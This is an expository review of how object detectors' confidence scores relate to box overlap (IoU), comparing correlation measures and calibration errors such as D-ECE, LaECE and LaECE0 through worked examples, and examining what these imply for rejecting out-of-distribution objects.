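# Calibration of object detectors' confidence scores against box overlap, and its effect on out-of-distribution detection

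## How a detector scores a box, and what it means to reject an unfamiliar object

An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangular box around each one and names its class. It also gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, drones and medical imaging software use detectors, and they often act only on boxes with high scores.

Research on calibration examines whether a detector's confidence scores are reliable, for instance whether boxes with higher scores fit their objects more tightly. Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to discard boxes on objects from classes the detector never learned. Calibration might help with OOD detection if a detector whose scores match the fit of its boxes on familiar objects also gives low scores to unfamiliar objects, so that their boxes are discarded.

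### From an image to a list of boxes

Much of the work on OOD objects still uses a two-stage design that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). One network proposes regions that might contain an object, and another classifies what is in them.

Given a photograph of a horse in a field, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, the network first condenses it into a grid of roughly 60 by 40 positions, each holding numbers that summarise the surrounding pixels. At every position it places nine reference rectangles, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, or about 20,000 in total. For each anchor it computes an objectness score (how likely the rectangle is to contain an object of any kind) and four numbers used to move and resize the rectangle to fit the object more closely.

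Hundreds of these rectangles may end up on the same horse. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes most of the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. In the setup of Ren and colleagues, this leaves about 2,000 regions, and at most the top 300 went on to the second stage in their main tests. The second stage computes a score for each class and adjusts the coordinates again. Several regions can still end up on the same object, so NMS has to run again, as *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains. Detectors commonly keep the 100 highest-scoring boxes after that, and an application then drops those below its own confidence threshold, ideally leaving one box labeled "horse" with a score of 0.97.

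Detectors produce class scores in different ways, and *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) sorts them by type. Faster R-CNN spreads a total probability of 1 over the known classes plus an extra "background" class. Others, such as RetinaNet, compute a separate yes-or-no score for each class, so a region showing a person on a chair can score high for both. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need NMS to remove duplicate boxes, while YOLO26 and the transformer-based DETR family learn to output a single box per object. All of these designs output scored boxes with class names.

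### Measuring the fit of a box

The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a human annotator has drawn the horse's box from corner (100, 100) to corner (200, 200), and the detector's box runs from (120, 110) to (220, 210). The shared rectangle is 80 pixels wide and 90 high, so its area is 7,200. Each box has an area of 10,000, so together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,200 = 12,800. The IoU is 7,200 / 12,800, or about 0.56.

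With a threshold of 0.5, this detection is a true positive because it has the right class and enough overlap. At 0.75, it would be a false positive. A box labelled "cow" would be a false positive at either threshold, however well it fitted. The choice of threshold matters most for small objects. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on finding people in infrared drone footage, gives the example of a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high. An error of two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically cuts its IoU to 0.30. The same error on the horse's box would leave an IoU of about 0.94.

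In a conventional detector, there is little reason to expect the confidence score to reflect how closely a box overlaps an object, because the training labels don't record the degree of overlap. In the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN, an anchor counts as a positive example if its IoU with a labelled object exceeds 0.7, and as a negative one if its IoU with every object is below 0.3. Anchors with IoUs of 0.72 and 0.98 both get the label 1. Training on these labels teaches the network to distinguish objects from background, but not to score the tighter box higher.

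Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection*, measured the correlation between class confidence and IoU in a standard detector, using boxes collected before NMS with an IoU above 0.5. It was 0.217, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. A separate small network that they trained to predict IoU reached 0.617. Because NMS keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap, the weak correlation led it to discard more than half of the boxes with an IoU above 0.9.

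That result describes a conventional score, but many recent detectors combine the class score with an estimate of how well the box fits, as Oksuz, Joy and Dokania point out in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*.

### Calibration

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage the forecaster uses. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes checking this with a graph of observed frequency against stated probability, on which perfect calibration is the diagonal. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, still publishes such graphs for its long-range forecasts and calls them reliability diagrams.

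Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, because a single prediction scored 0.7 is either right or wrong. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that ten predictions at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven are correct, and that in practice one groups similar scores into bins and compares each bin's average score with the fraction of its predictions that are correct.

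Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a detector's scores separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones, which rejection requires. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

For a detector there are at least two things to calibrate against. One can ask whether 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are true positives, or whether boxes with a score of 0.8 have an average IoU of 0.8. The second property is overlap calibration, and it differs from mere correlation. A detector that gave every box a score of exactly half its IoU would rank its boxes perfectly, and every score would still be wrong. (Several error measures combine correctness and overlap in different ways.)

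### Unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar images, changed conditions

A detector learns a fixed list of classes from one collection of images. Anything that fits both the list and the collection is in-distribution (ID). An input can fail to be ID in more than one way, and the literature does not always distinguish between these ways.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the input looks different but the classes stay the same. If a system was trained only on daytime images and never learned bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a night scene is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes.

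For a detector trained to detect horses but not giraffes, a giraffe is an OOD object. A photograph that contains giraffes and nothing from the detector's list of classes is an OOD image, by the definition that Oksuz and colleagues use. A horse in fog, or one photographed with an unfamiliar camera, is a case of domain shift. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) list weather, sensors, geography and scene layout among its causes, and stress that it can disrupt how a detector classifies objects and how it places boxes separately.

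The distinction matters because a detector should reject the giraffe but keep the foggy horse, which is still a horse. *COOkeD* (2025) accordingly counts inputs with only a covariate shift as in-distribution. Oksuz and colleagues corrupt test images with fog, blur or noise, and penalise a detector for rejecting the mild and moderate versions. For the harshest, they allow the detector to accept or reject the object, because too little of it may be left to recognise.

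The background class does not solve the problem of giraffes, because it covers only what the training images happened to contain, such as grass, trees and sky. Dhamija and colleagues point out that no dataset can sample everything else. Their Faster R-CNN, trained to detect the 20 classes of a standard photograph collection, labelled an elephant "cow" with a confidence of 0.96. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) show a more recent example in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, where the detector labelled a giraffe "horse", also at 0.96. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) warn in *FindMeIfYouCan* that a detector may instead miss an unknown object altogether, which leaves no box for a later test to reject.

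### Rejection by threshold

Rejection applies only to the boxes that the detector draws. Each box gets an acceptance score, and the system discards any box whose score falls below a threshold. The simplest acceptance score is the confidence itself, but there are others. Lee and colleagues compare the image features inside a box with those of the known classes, and their method gives the giraffe a score of 0.002 and a real horse 0.92. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of setting the threshold so that about 95% of the ID boxes pass.

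Researchers report two figures for how well this works. A made-up test with 25 boxes shows how to compute them:

| Boxes | Acceptance scores |
|---|---|
| 20 on ID objects | 0.98 (ten boxes), 0.90 (seven), 0.60 (two), 0.30 (one) |
| 5 on OOD objects | 0.95, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID box scores higher than a random OOD box, with a tie counting as half. Of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, the ID box scores higher in 83 and ties in two, so the AUROC is 84 / 100 = 0.84. A value of 0.5 would mean that the scores rank ID boxes above OOD boxes no better than chance, and a value of 1 would mean that every ID box scores higher than every OOD box.

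FPR95 is the share of OOD boxes accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID boxes. Accepting 19 of the 20 ID boxes requires a threshold of 0.60. Three of the five OOD boxes score at least 0.60, so the FPR95 is 60%. A "false positive" here is an OOD box that the system accepts, not a detection with the wrong class or too little overlap.

Both figures depend only on the order of the scores. Square every number in the table and neither changes.

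Real results are close to this example. Du and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN on objects outside its 20 classes, using its highest class probability as the acceptance score. On one of their two sets of unfamiliar images, it reached an AUROC of 83% and an FPR95 of 71%. A conventional confidence score therefore helps somewhat to tell unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, but a threshold that keeps nearly all the familiar objects also accepts most of the unfamiliar ones. Their method, which trains the detector with artificial outliers, raised the AUROC to 89% and lowered the FPR95 to 48%.

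### One box or the whole image

Du and colleagues reject individual boxes because part of an image can be unfamiliar while the rest is ordinary. In a photograph of a giraffe beside a horse, a test on each box can reject the giraffe and keep the horse.

Oksuz and colleagues reject whole images instead. They subtract each box's confidence from 1 to get an uncertainty, average the three lowest uncertainties in the image, and reject the image if the average exceeds a threshold. If the three highest confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the image's uncertainty is 0.2. For a Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, this method gave an AUROC of 94.1%. Averaging over all the boxes gave 84.1%, probably because most of the hundred or so boxes in an image are noise.

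They object to the box-level test because, unless someone labels every pixel of the training images, nobody can tell whether an unlabelled lamp post was background that the detector learned to ignore or an object absent from its training images. The objection is fair, and an image without any known object is easier to define. But the image-level test accepts or rejects each photograph as a whole. If the horse beside the giraffe scores high enough, the photograph passes, and so does the giraffe's box. Image-level and box-level AUROC therefore measure different things, and one can improve without the other.

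The argument for using calibrated scores to reject unfamiliar objects is that a detector never trained on giraffes will probably box them badly. If its scores follow the fit of its boxes, those boxes will get low scores, and a threshold will remove them. But researchers usually check the agreement between score and overlap on true positives, and no box on a giraffe can be a true positive. That check therefore doesn't show whether a change in training that makes scores follow IoU more closely on horses, cows and people also makes the detector reject more giraffes for the same number of horses lost.

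## Measuring the agreement between confidence and overlap

Researchers compare a detector's confidence scores with IoU using a correlation coefficient, which measures whether the two rise and fall together, or a calibration error, which measures how far apart their values are. One measure can show good agreement while the other shows poor agreement on the same boxes, and both can change with the choice of boxes. A reported improvement in agreement may therefore reflect a higher correlation, a lower calibration error or a different choice of boxes, and not all of these are relevant to rejecting out-of-distribution detections.

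### Correlation coefficients

Suppose a detector finds four horses. Its boxes have IoUs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96.

Pearson's coefficient measures how close such pairs lie to a straight line:

Pearson = cov(s, u) / (sd(s) × sd(u))

Here s stands for the scores, u for the IoUs, and sd for the standard deviation. The covariance, cov, is the average product of the deviations of s and u from their means. For the four horses, the covariance is 0.00125. The standard deviations are about 0.0112 and 0.112, and their product is also 0.00125, so the coefficient is 1, its highest possible value.

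Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of values, so it depends only on order. It is also 1 here, because ranking the boxes by score gives the same order as ranking them by overlap. The two coefficients differ when the order is right but the spacing is uneven. With scores of 0.99, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, Spearman's coefficient would still be 1, while Pearson's would fall to about 0.79.

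The concordance coefficient is stricter, and reaches 1 only if every score equals its IoU:

Concordance = 2 cov(s, u) / (var(s) + var(u) + (mean of s − mean of u)²)

The variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation. The four horses give 0.0025 / (0.000125 + 0.0125 + 0.0506), or about 0.04.

The four boxes therefore have a perfect correlation by two measures and almost none by the third. The mean score is 0.975 and the mean IoU is 0.75, a gap of 0.225. The last box has a score of 0.96 but an IoU of only 0.6, so its score is a poor estimate of fit. Scores can thus correlate perfectly with IoU in the usual sense without being calibrated to it. Subtracting 0.225 from every score would make the means equal but raise the concordance only to about 0.20, since the scores would still span 0.03 while the IoUs span 0.30.

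### Correlation within an image and within a class

*Correlation Loss* (Kahraman, Oksuz and colleagues, 2023) measured the correlation between confidence and overlap at two stages of detection. It used Spearman's coefficient at both so that the measure would not also depend on how accurate the boxes and classes were.

Image-level correlation concerns the raw boxes, before non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates:

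image-level correlation = average over images of Spearman(IoUs, scores)

The correlation includes only positive boxes, which are those that the detector's training rules match to a labelled object. Several positive boxes may cover the same object, and a higher correlation makes non-maximum suppression (NMS) more likely to keep the one that fits it most tightly.

Class-level correlation concerns the boxes that are left at the end:

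class-level correlation = average over classes of Spearman(IoUs, scores)

For each class, the calculation pools the true positives from the whole test set. False positives do not enter.

On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, the image-level figure ranged from 27.2% to 33.8% across six versions of ATSS, a one-stage detector. The class-level figure ranged from 37.5% to 47.0% across the same six versions and two detectors that need no NMS. These percentages are the correlation coefficient times 100. The ATSS versions were trained differently, and several used methods meant to raise the correlation, but even these scored far below the 100% that a perfect ordering would give.

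Kahraman and colleagues reordered a trained detector's scores by hand to find out how much a better ordering could improve accuracy, which they measured by average precision (AP). To compute AP for one class, one ranks the boxes from highest score to lowest and, after each box, calculates the precision (the share of boxes so far that are true positives) and the recall (the share of labelled objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The COCO version averages this over all classes and over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

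The class-level test leaves every box where it is and leaves the scores of false positives alone. Within each class, it hands out the existing scores of the true positives again, with the highest score going to the tightest box. That gives an upper bound on AP. Handing them out in the opposite order gives a lower bound. The image-level test does the same to the positive boxes of each image before NMS. For ATSS trained with focal loss, a common classification loss that takes no account of IoU, the results were:

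| Scores reordered | Measure | Worst order | Actual order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each class, after NMS | AP | 30.2 | 38.7 | 48.7 |
| Within each class, after NMS | AP at IoU 0.50 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Within each class, after NMS | AP at IoU 0.75 | 27.3 | 41.5 | 53.6 |
| Within each image, before NMS | AP | 25.6 | 38.7 | 55.8 |

AP at 0.50 does not change in the class-level test, because every reordered box is a true positive at that threshold, whichever score it gets. At 0.75, some of these boxes become false positives. If a loose box has a score of 0.9 and a tight one 0.8, the loose box ranks first and counts as an error, so the precision at the tight box is 1/2. Swapping the two scores raises that precision to 1.

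The gain of ten points shows why developers of detectors care about correlation, but raising the correlation in this way would not improve rejection. The class-level test only moves scores from one true positive to another, so the distribution of scores on familiar objects stays the same, as would the scores of any boxes on giraffes. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on these two distributions, so neither would change even if the correlation rose to 1. A real change in training does more than reassign scores and may well affect rejection, but the higher correlation among true positives would not be the cause.

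A high correlation does not guarantee accurate detection. Of the six versions of ATSS, the one with the highest image-level correlation also had the lowest AP, at 37.7. Kahraman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a detector ranks its boxes perfectly but has no true positives, because none of the boxes reaches an IoU of 0.5.

### Calibration errors

Calibration errors measure how far confidence scores are from their correct values. Most group boxes into bins of similar score, then compare each bin's average score with another quantity. That quantity differs between calibration errors, and so does the score that counts as correct for a given box. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a street scene in which one car's box has an IoU of 0.74 and another's has 0.48. A third case to consider is a pure false positive, a box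 that overlaps no object of its class.

The oldest of these measures still in wide use is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which Küppers and colleagues proposed in 2020. It compares confidence with precision:

D-ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |s̄ₖ − precisionₖ|

The sum runs over the bins. Bin k holds nₖ of the n boxes, s̄ₖ is their mean score, and precisionₖ is the share of them that are true positives, usually at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Multiplying out shows what the formula implies for a single box. The mean score is the sum of the scores divided by nₖ, and the precision is the number of true positives divided by nₖ, so nₖ cancels and the bin contributes

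(1 / n) × |sum over true positives of (s − 1) + sum over false positives of s|

This error is zero if every true positive has a score of 1 and every false positive has a score of 0. The car with an IoU of 0.74 has a target of 1, and the car with an IoU of 0.48 has a target of 0, the same as a box on an empty road. The error can also be zero when scores differ from these targets, because differences of opposite sign cancel within a bin.

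D-ECE takes no account of fit once a box has passed the threshold. Oksuz and colleagues proposed the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE) for that reason. They require the confidence to match precision multiplied by the average IoU of the true positives. For one class:

LaECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |s̄ₖ − precisionₖ × ūₖ|

Here ūₖ is the mean IoU of the true positives in bin k. The measure uses 25 equal-width bins and averages the result over classes, so that a common class such as "person" does not dominate. Computing the error separately for each class also keeps some errors from cancelling out. For example, if a detector produces equal numbers of horse and cow detections, all with a confidence of 0.8, and precision is 0.9 for horses and 0.7 for cows, a pooled D-ECE can be zero although both classes are off by 0.1.

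The product of precision and mean IoU is the sum of the true positives' IoUs divided by the number of boxes in the bin. The bin's contribution is therefore calculated as before, but with each true positive's IoU replacing the 1. The first car's target becomes 0.74. The second car's target is still 0, because its box's IoU is 0.02 below the threshold.

Kuzucu and colleagues object to that jump. A box with an IoU of 0.48 has found a car, roughly, and a score of 0 hides this from whatever system uses the detections. They set the threshold to zero instead, so that any overlap with an object of the right class counts. Precision then drops out of the formula, leaving LaECE0:

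LaECE0 = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |s̄ₖ − ūₖ|

The mean IoU ūₖ now includes all the boxes in the bin, with pure false positives given an IoU of 0. The second car's target is 0.48.

Their other measure, LaACE0, does away with bins and compares every box with its own IoU:

LaACE0 = (1 / n) Σᵢ |sᵢ − uᵢ|

Both measures are again averages over classes. The table collects the targets, with true positives for D-ECE and LaECE defined at 0.5.

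| Measure | What the score should match | IoU 0.74 | IoU 0.48 | Pure false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | Precision in the bin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LaECE | Precision × mean IoU of true positives in the bin | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| LaECE0 | Mean IoU of all boxes in the bin | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| LaACE0 | IoU of the box itself | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |

For example, a detector might give four boxes of one class a score of 0.8 when their IoUs are 0.9, 0.74, 0.48 and 0. Half are true positives, so D-ECE is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30. The mean IoU of the two true positives is 0.82, so LaECE is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.39. The mean IoU of all four boxes is 0.53, so LaECE0 is 0.8 − 0.53 = 0.27. LaACE0 averages the gaps between each box's score and IoU, which are 0.1, 0.06, 0.32 and 0.8, to give 0.32. An error of 0.30 therefore describes a different detector under each measure.

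If the detector labels a giraffe "horse" and no real horse overlaps the box, the box belongs in the last column. All four measures give it a target of 0, which is the right target for rejecting it. This makes them more relevant to rejection than a correlation over true positives, which leaves such boxes out. But all four are averages, so a few confident boxes on giraffes barely change them when there are thousands of boxes on horses, cows and grass.

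LaACE0 is never smaller than LaECE0. In LaECE0, a score that is too high for one box can offset a score that is too low for another in the same bin, whereas LaACE0 counts each box's error separately. Two boxes scored 0.6, with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.3, have an LaECE0 of zero and an LaACE0 of 0.3. For Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, Kuzucu and colleagues found an LaECE0 of 12.7% with 25 bins and an LaACE0 of 27.1%. LaECE0 rose towards the LaACE0 value as they repeatedly doubled the number of bins, up to 12,800.

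Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted scores after training with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function that replaces each score with the typical IoU of boxes with similar scores. This cut Deformable DETR's LaECE0 from 12.7% to 7.7%, but its LaACE0 only from 27.1% to 23.1%. Most of the box-by-box error remained because the function gives the same new score to any two boxes of the same class that had the same original score, even if their IoUs differ.

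LaACE0 is harder to satisfy than LaECE0, but it can fall when a detector becomes overconfident. Suppose ten boxes share one score, and six have an IoU of 0.9 while four are false positives with an IoU of 0. Their mean IoU is 0.54, so a score of 0.54 makes LaECE0 zero and LaACE0 about 0.43. Raising the score to 0.9 lowers LaACE0 to 0.36, although the boxes are now badly overconfident. This happens because the average absolute error is smallest at the median IoU, which is 0.9. A detector tuned only to reduce LaACE0 could therefore give high scores to a group of boxes even though 40% of them overlap no object.

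LaECE0 and LaACE0 can rank detectors differently. On COCO, EVA had a worse LaECE0 than GLIP (17.4% against 13.0%) but a better LaACE0 (21.2% against 25.3%).

Improving one error can make another worse, as further results from Kuzucu and colleagues show. They adjusted Deformable DETR's scores with Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the scores on a logarithmic scale, and with isotonic regression, each time fitted to a chosen target. All errors are percentages for boxes with scores above 0.30:

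| Adjustment | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Platt scaling fitted to D-ECE's targets | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Isotonic regression fitted to LaECE's targets | 10.2 | 8.9 |

A detector with a D-ECE of 0.9% is almost perfectly calibrated by the most common measure, yet its confidence scores were further from its boxes' overlap with the ground truth than before. A low D-ECE is no evidence that scores are calibrated to overlap, but much of the literature on calibrated detectors reports only D-ECE.

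LaECE and LaECE0 also combine how many boxes match an object with how well those boxes fit, which a user might want to measure separately. An average score of 0.6 is correct by either measure whether all the boxes have an IoU of 0.6 or 60% of them fit perfectly and 40% overlap no object. The difference matters for rejection because only the second case has boxes to reject.

### Calibration error without bins

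The number and width of the bins are arbitrary, and a different choice gives a different error. Binning boxes by more properties makes this problem worse. Lane describes versions of D-ECE in which Küppers and colleagues binned boxes by position, width and height as well as score. They found that calibration tends to be worse near the edges of an image, which can't be seen from a single overall error. But five bins for each of the five properties make 3,125 cells, many of them nearly empty. They left out cells with fewer than eight boxes, and so discarded a good part of the data.

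Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, replace the bins with a weighted average. They first apply a link function to each box's IoU to get a degree of correctness, z, between 0 and 1. A step function gives 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it, which is how D-ECE defines correctness. The identity function makes z the IoU itself. They equate this with LaECE, though it is closer to LaECE0, since LaECE sets the value to 0 below its threshold. The link function can also be a ramp, such as one that rises from 0 at an IoU of 0.5 to 1 at an IoU of 1. The car with an IoU of 0.74 would then have a z of 0.48.

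The error for one class is then

(1 / n) Σᵢ |mᵢ − sᵢ|

where mᵢ is the average z of all the other boxes, weighted by how close their scores are to that of box i:

mᵢ = Σⱼ w(sᵢ, sⱼ) zⱼ / Σⱼ w(sᵢ, sⱼ), for all j other than i

Suppose a box has a score of 0.80, and three other boxes have scores of 0.79, 0.82 and 0.30, with IoUs of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. If the weights for these scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, then with the identity link the weighted average is (0.7 + 0.48) / 1.8, or about 0.66, so the first box contributes a gap of 0.14. Repeating this for every box and averaging the gaps gives the error. Popordanoska and colleagues set the weights with a function, called a kernel, that is suited to values between 0 and 1, and choose its width from the data.

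As the number of boxes grows, the estimate converges to the true calibration error. It also changes smoothly with the scores, so a developer can add it to a training loss, which is harder with a binned estimate. Its drawback is that it compares every box with every other, so doubling the number of boxes quadruples the computation.

For measurement, though, the kernel estimate seems only modestly better than bins. In an artificial test where Popordanoska and colleagues knew the correct error, their estimate and D-ECE performed about equally well, and both were good after a few thousand points. The choice of link matters far more than the choice between bins and kernel, because the link determines whether the result concerns overlap at all.

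### Averaging over IoU thresholds

AP is an average over ten IoU thresholds, and Popordanoska and colleagues report D-ECE averaged in the same way. A box that passes more thresholds fits better, so averaging may seem a natural way to make D-ECE reflect fit.

Kuzucu and colleagues show why it does not. Suppose a box has an IoU of 0.60 and a score of s. At a threshold of 0.50 it is a true positive with an error of 1 − s, and at 0.75 it is a false positive with an error of s. The average error is (1 − s + s) / 2 = 0.5, whatever the score. The car with an IoU of 0.74 also has an average error of 0.5 over all ten thresholds, because it passes five and fails five.

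A box with an IoU of 0.82 passes seven of the ten thresholds, so its average error is 0.7 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × s, which is smallest when s is 1. A box with an IoU of 0.66 passes four, and its average error is smallest when s is 0. Minimizing the average error therefore pushes scores towards 0 or 1 instead of towards the IoU.

Putting many boxes in each bin reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the precision in a bin is 0.9 at the looser threshold and 0.5 at the stricter one. Any mean score between 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same average error, 0.2, and no score gives zero. The average error would therefore stay the same if a detector's scores in that bin moved from 0.55 to 0.85. The objection seems decisive against measuring overlap this way, and the average is unnecessary because LaECE0 compares scores with IoU directly.

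### True positives or all boxes

The choice of boxes can change a result as much as the choice of formula. In the earlier example of four horses, the scores and IoUs have a Spearman coefficient of 1. Adding one pure false positive with a score of 0.995, such as a giraffe labelled "horse", lowers the coefficient to exactly 0, because the new box has the highest score and the lowest IoU.

Adding boxes can also make a detector's confidence seem to agree with overlap better than it does. If we reverse the scores of the horses, so that the tightest box has 0.96 and the loosest 0.99, Pearson's coefficient is −1. Adding four background boxes with an IoU of 0 and a score of 0.01 raises it to about 0.97. The coefficient rises because the horses and the background differ so much in both score and IoU, even though the detector still ranks the horses in exactly the wrong order.

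A correlation over all boxes mostly measures whether a detector separates objects from background, while a correlation over true positives measures whether it can tell tight boxes from loose ones. The first is more relevant to rejecting out-of-distribution objects, but it includes many easy background boxes that have little in common with an object such as a giraffe. If a paper reports a score–overlap correlation without specifying the boxes, readers cannot tell which of these it measured.

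Calibration error also depends on the rule for matching boxes to objects. For three-dimensional detection, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses D-ECE and LaECE with 25 bins each, but counts a box as a true positive if its centre is close enough to the centre of an object. Matching by distance does not guarantee any particular overlap, so these errors are not comparable with those for two-dimensional detection.

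### Score thresholds and dummy detections

The COCO validation images contain 7.3 labelled objects on average, but ATSS outputs 86.4 boxes per image, most of which have low scores and aren't on any object. These boxes barely lower AP because they rank last by score, but they do affect calibration errors.

Oksuz and colleagues showed that adding useless boxes to a detector's output can lower its LaECE. Wherever an image had fewer boxes than the allowed maximum, they filled the remaining places with one-pixel dummy boxes, each with a random class and a score of 0. These scores are correct because the dummies match no object. As they raised the maximum from 100 to 300 and then 500, LaECE fell steadily, as if the detector were becoming better calibrated, while AP did not change.

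This happens because a dummy adds nothing to the sum of gaps in its bin but adds one to the total number of boxes, n. Adding 2,000 dummies to a class with 1,000 real boxes cuts its LaECE to exactly a third. D-ECE, LaECE0 and LaACE0 fall in the same way. Real low-scoring boxes on grass or sky have nearly the same effect as dummies, so a detector can look well calibrated just because it outputs many such boxes.

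An earlier measure that Lane describes, the average calibration error of Neumann and colleagues, avoids this by giving every bin equal weight, so the many boxes with confidence near 0 count as only one bin. But a bin with three boxes then counts as much as one with three thousand, and the error does not reflect how far a box's overlap exceeds the threshold.

Researchers more often discard low-scoring boxes first, commonly keeping those that score above 0.30 when computing D-ECE, but the choice of threshold can change which detector or calibration method ranks best. Among the five detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared, RS R-CNN, a two-stage detector trained with a ranking loss, had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 but the best at 0.70. They also compared methods for calibrating Deformable DETR. Cal-DETR came first only at 0.30, the threshold its developers had used, and a simple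 rescaling of the scores did better at every other threshold.

The kernel estimate of calibration error also depends on the score threshold. Popordanoska and colleagues measured one Faster R-CNN on street scenes and found an error of 22.6% when they kept boxes scoring above 0.1 and 28.5% when they kept boxes scoring above 0.5. The network and its predictions were the same, and the higher threshold only removed easy low-scoring boxes.

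### Choosing the threshold with LRP

Oksuz and colleagues and Kuzucu and colleagues both set a separate threshold for each detector, using the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP). It combines false positives, missed objects and loose boxes in one number:

LRP = (FP + FN + sum over true positives of (1 − u) / (1 − τ)) / (FP + FN + TP)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed objects, and τ is the IoU threshold for a true positive. LRP ranges from 0 for a perfect detector to 1 for a detector with no true positives.

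Suppose an image contains three horses. One box has an IoU of 0.74 with the first horse, another has an IoU of 0.48 with the second, and a third box lies on a bush. The third horse has no box. With τ at 0.5, there is one true positive, two false positives and two missed horses. The true positive adds 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52, so LRP is (2 + 2 + 0.52) / 5, or about 0.90. With τ at 0, there are two true positives, one false positive and one missed horse, so LRP is (1 + 1 + 0.26 + 0.52) / 4, or about 0.70.

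Lowering the score threshold adds false positives and raising it misses objects, so LRP is usually lowest at an intermediate threshold. AP has no such optimum, because discarding boxes never improves it. Oksuz and colleagues found the lowest LRP at a threshold of about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. At these thresholds, each detector kept about six boxes per image, close to the number of labelled objects. Using 0.30 for both would have suited ATSS but given Faster R-CNN many extra false positives.

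Once the threshold is fixed, LRP depends on which boxes remain and how well they fit, not on their scores, so it is not itself a calibration error. But researchers can use it to choose a threshold for reasons other than making the calibration error small. Dummy detections raise LRP because each one is a false positive.

### Missed objects and duplicate boxes

None of the four calibration errors counts objects that the detector misses, since a missed object has no box and therefore no score. A detector that keeps only its few highest-confidence boxes may therefore have an error close to zero while missing most of the objects.

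Lane describes several measures by Conde, Lopes and Premebida that close this gap. The simplest, the quadratic global calibration score, adds (1 − s)² for each true positive, s² for each false positive and 1 for each missed object, where s is the confidence score. A giraffe detected as a horse with a score of 0.96 would add 0.92, almost as much as a missed object. The measure does not distinguish tight true positives from loose ones, so it tests confidence against correctness, not overlap.

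Detection transformers raise a further difficulty because they can give a score near 0 to a box that closely overlaps an object. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) traces this to how the detectors are trained. A typical one outputs several hundred boxes per image. In training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one box, and the loss treats every other box as background. The detector therefore learns to give the paired box a meaningful score and the others a score near 0.

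For such a detector, a single horse may have one box with an IoU of 0.92 and a score of 0.9, and five more with IoUs around 0.9 and scores of 0.02. Whether the five are well calibrated depends on the matching rule. If each horse can match only one box, the five are duplicates with a target of 0, so their scores are nearly correct. Comparing each box with the nearest horse instead gives them a target of about 0.9, which makes their scores too low by about 0.88. The correlation between score and overlap would therefore be very poor under the second rule, even though the detector behaves as it was trained to.

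Park and colleagues propose an object-level calibration error, which they compute for each labelled object instead of each box. They average the class probabilities of the remaining boxes that overlap the object by at least 0.5. They then sum, over all classes, the squared difference between the averaged probability and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An object with no such box counts as an error of 1. They repeat this at an overlap of 0.75 and average the two results.

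In the example, keeping only the main box gives an error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, ignoring the other classes. Keeping all six boxes lowers the average probability to 1.0 / 6, or 0.17, and raises the error to 0.69. Removing all six gives an error of 1. The error is therefore lowest with a threshold that removes the duplicates but keeps the main box. For Cal-DETR the best threshold was about 0.3, while D-ECE and LaECE0 were often lowest with a threshold close to 1, which leaves almost no boxes.

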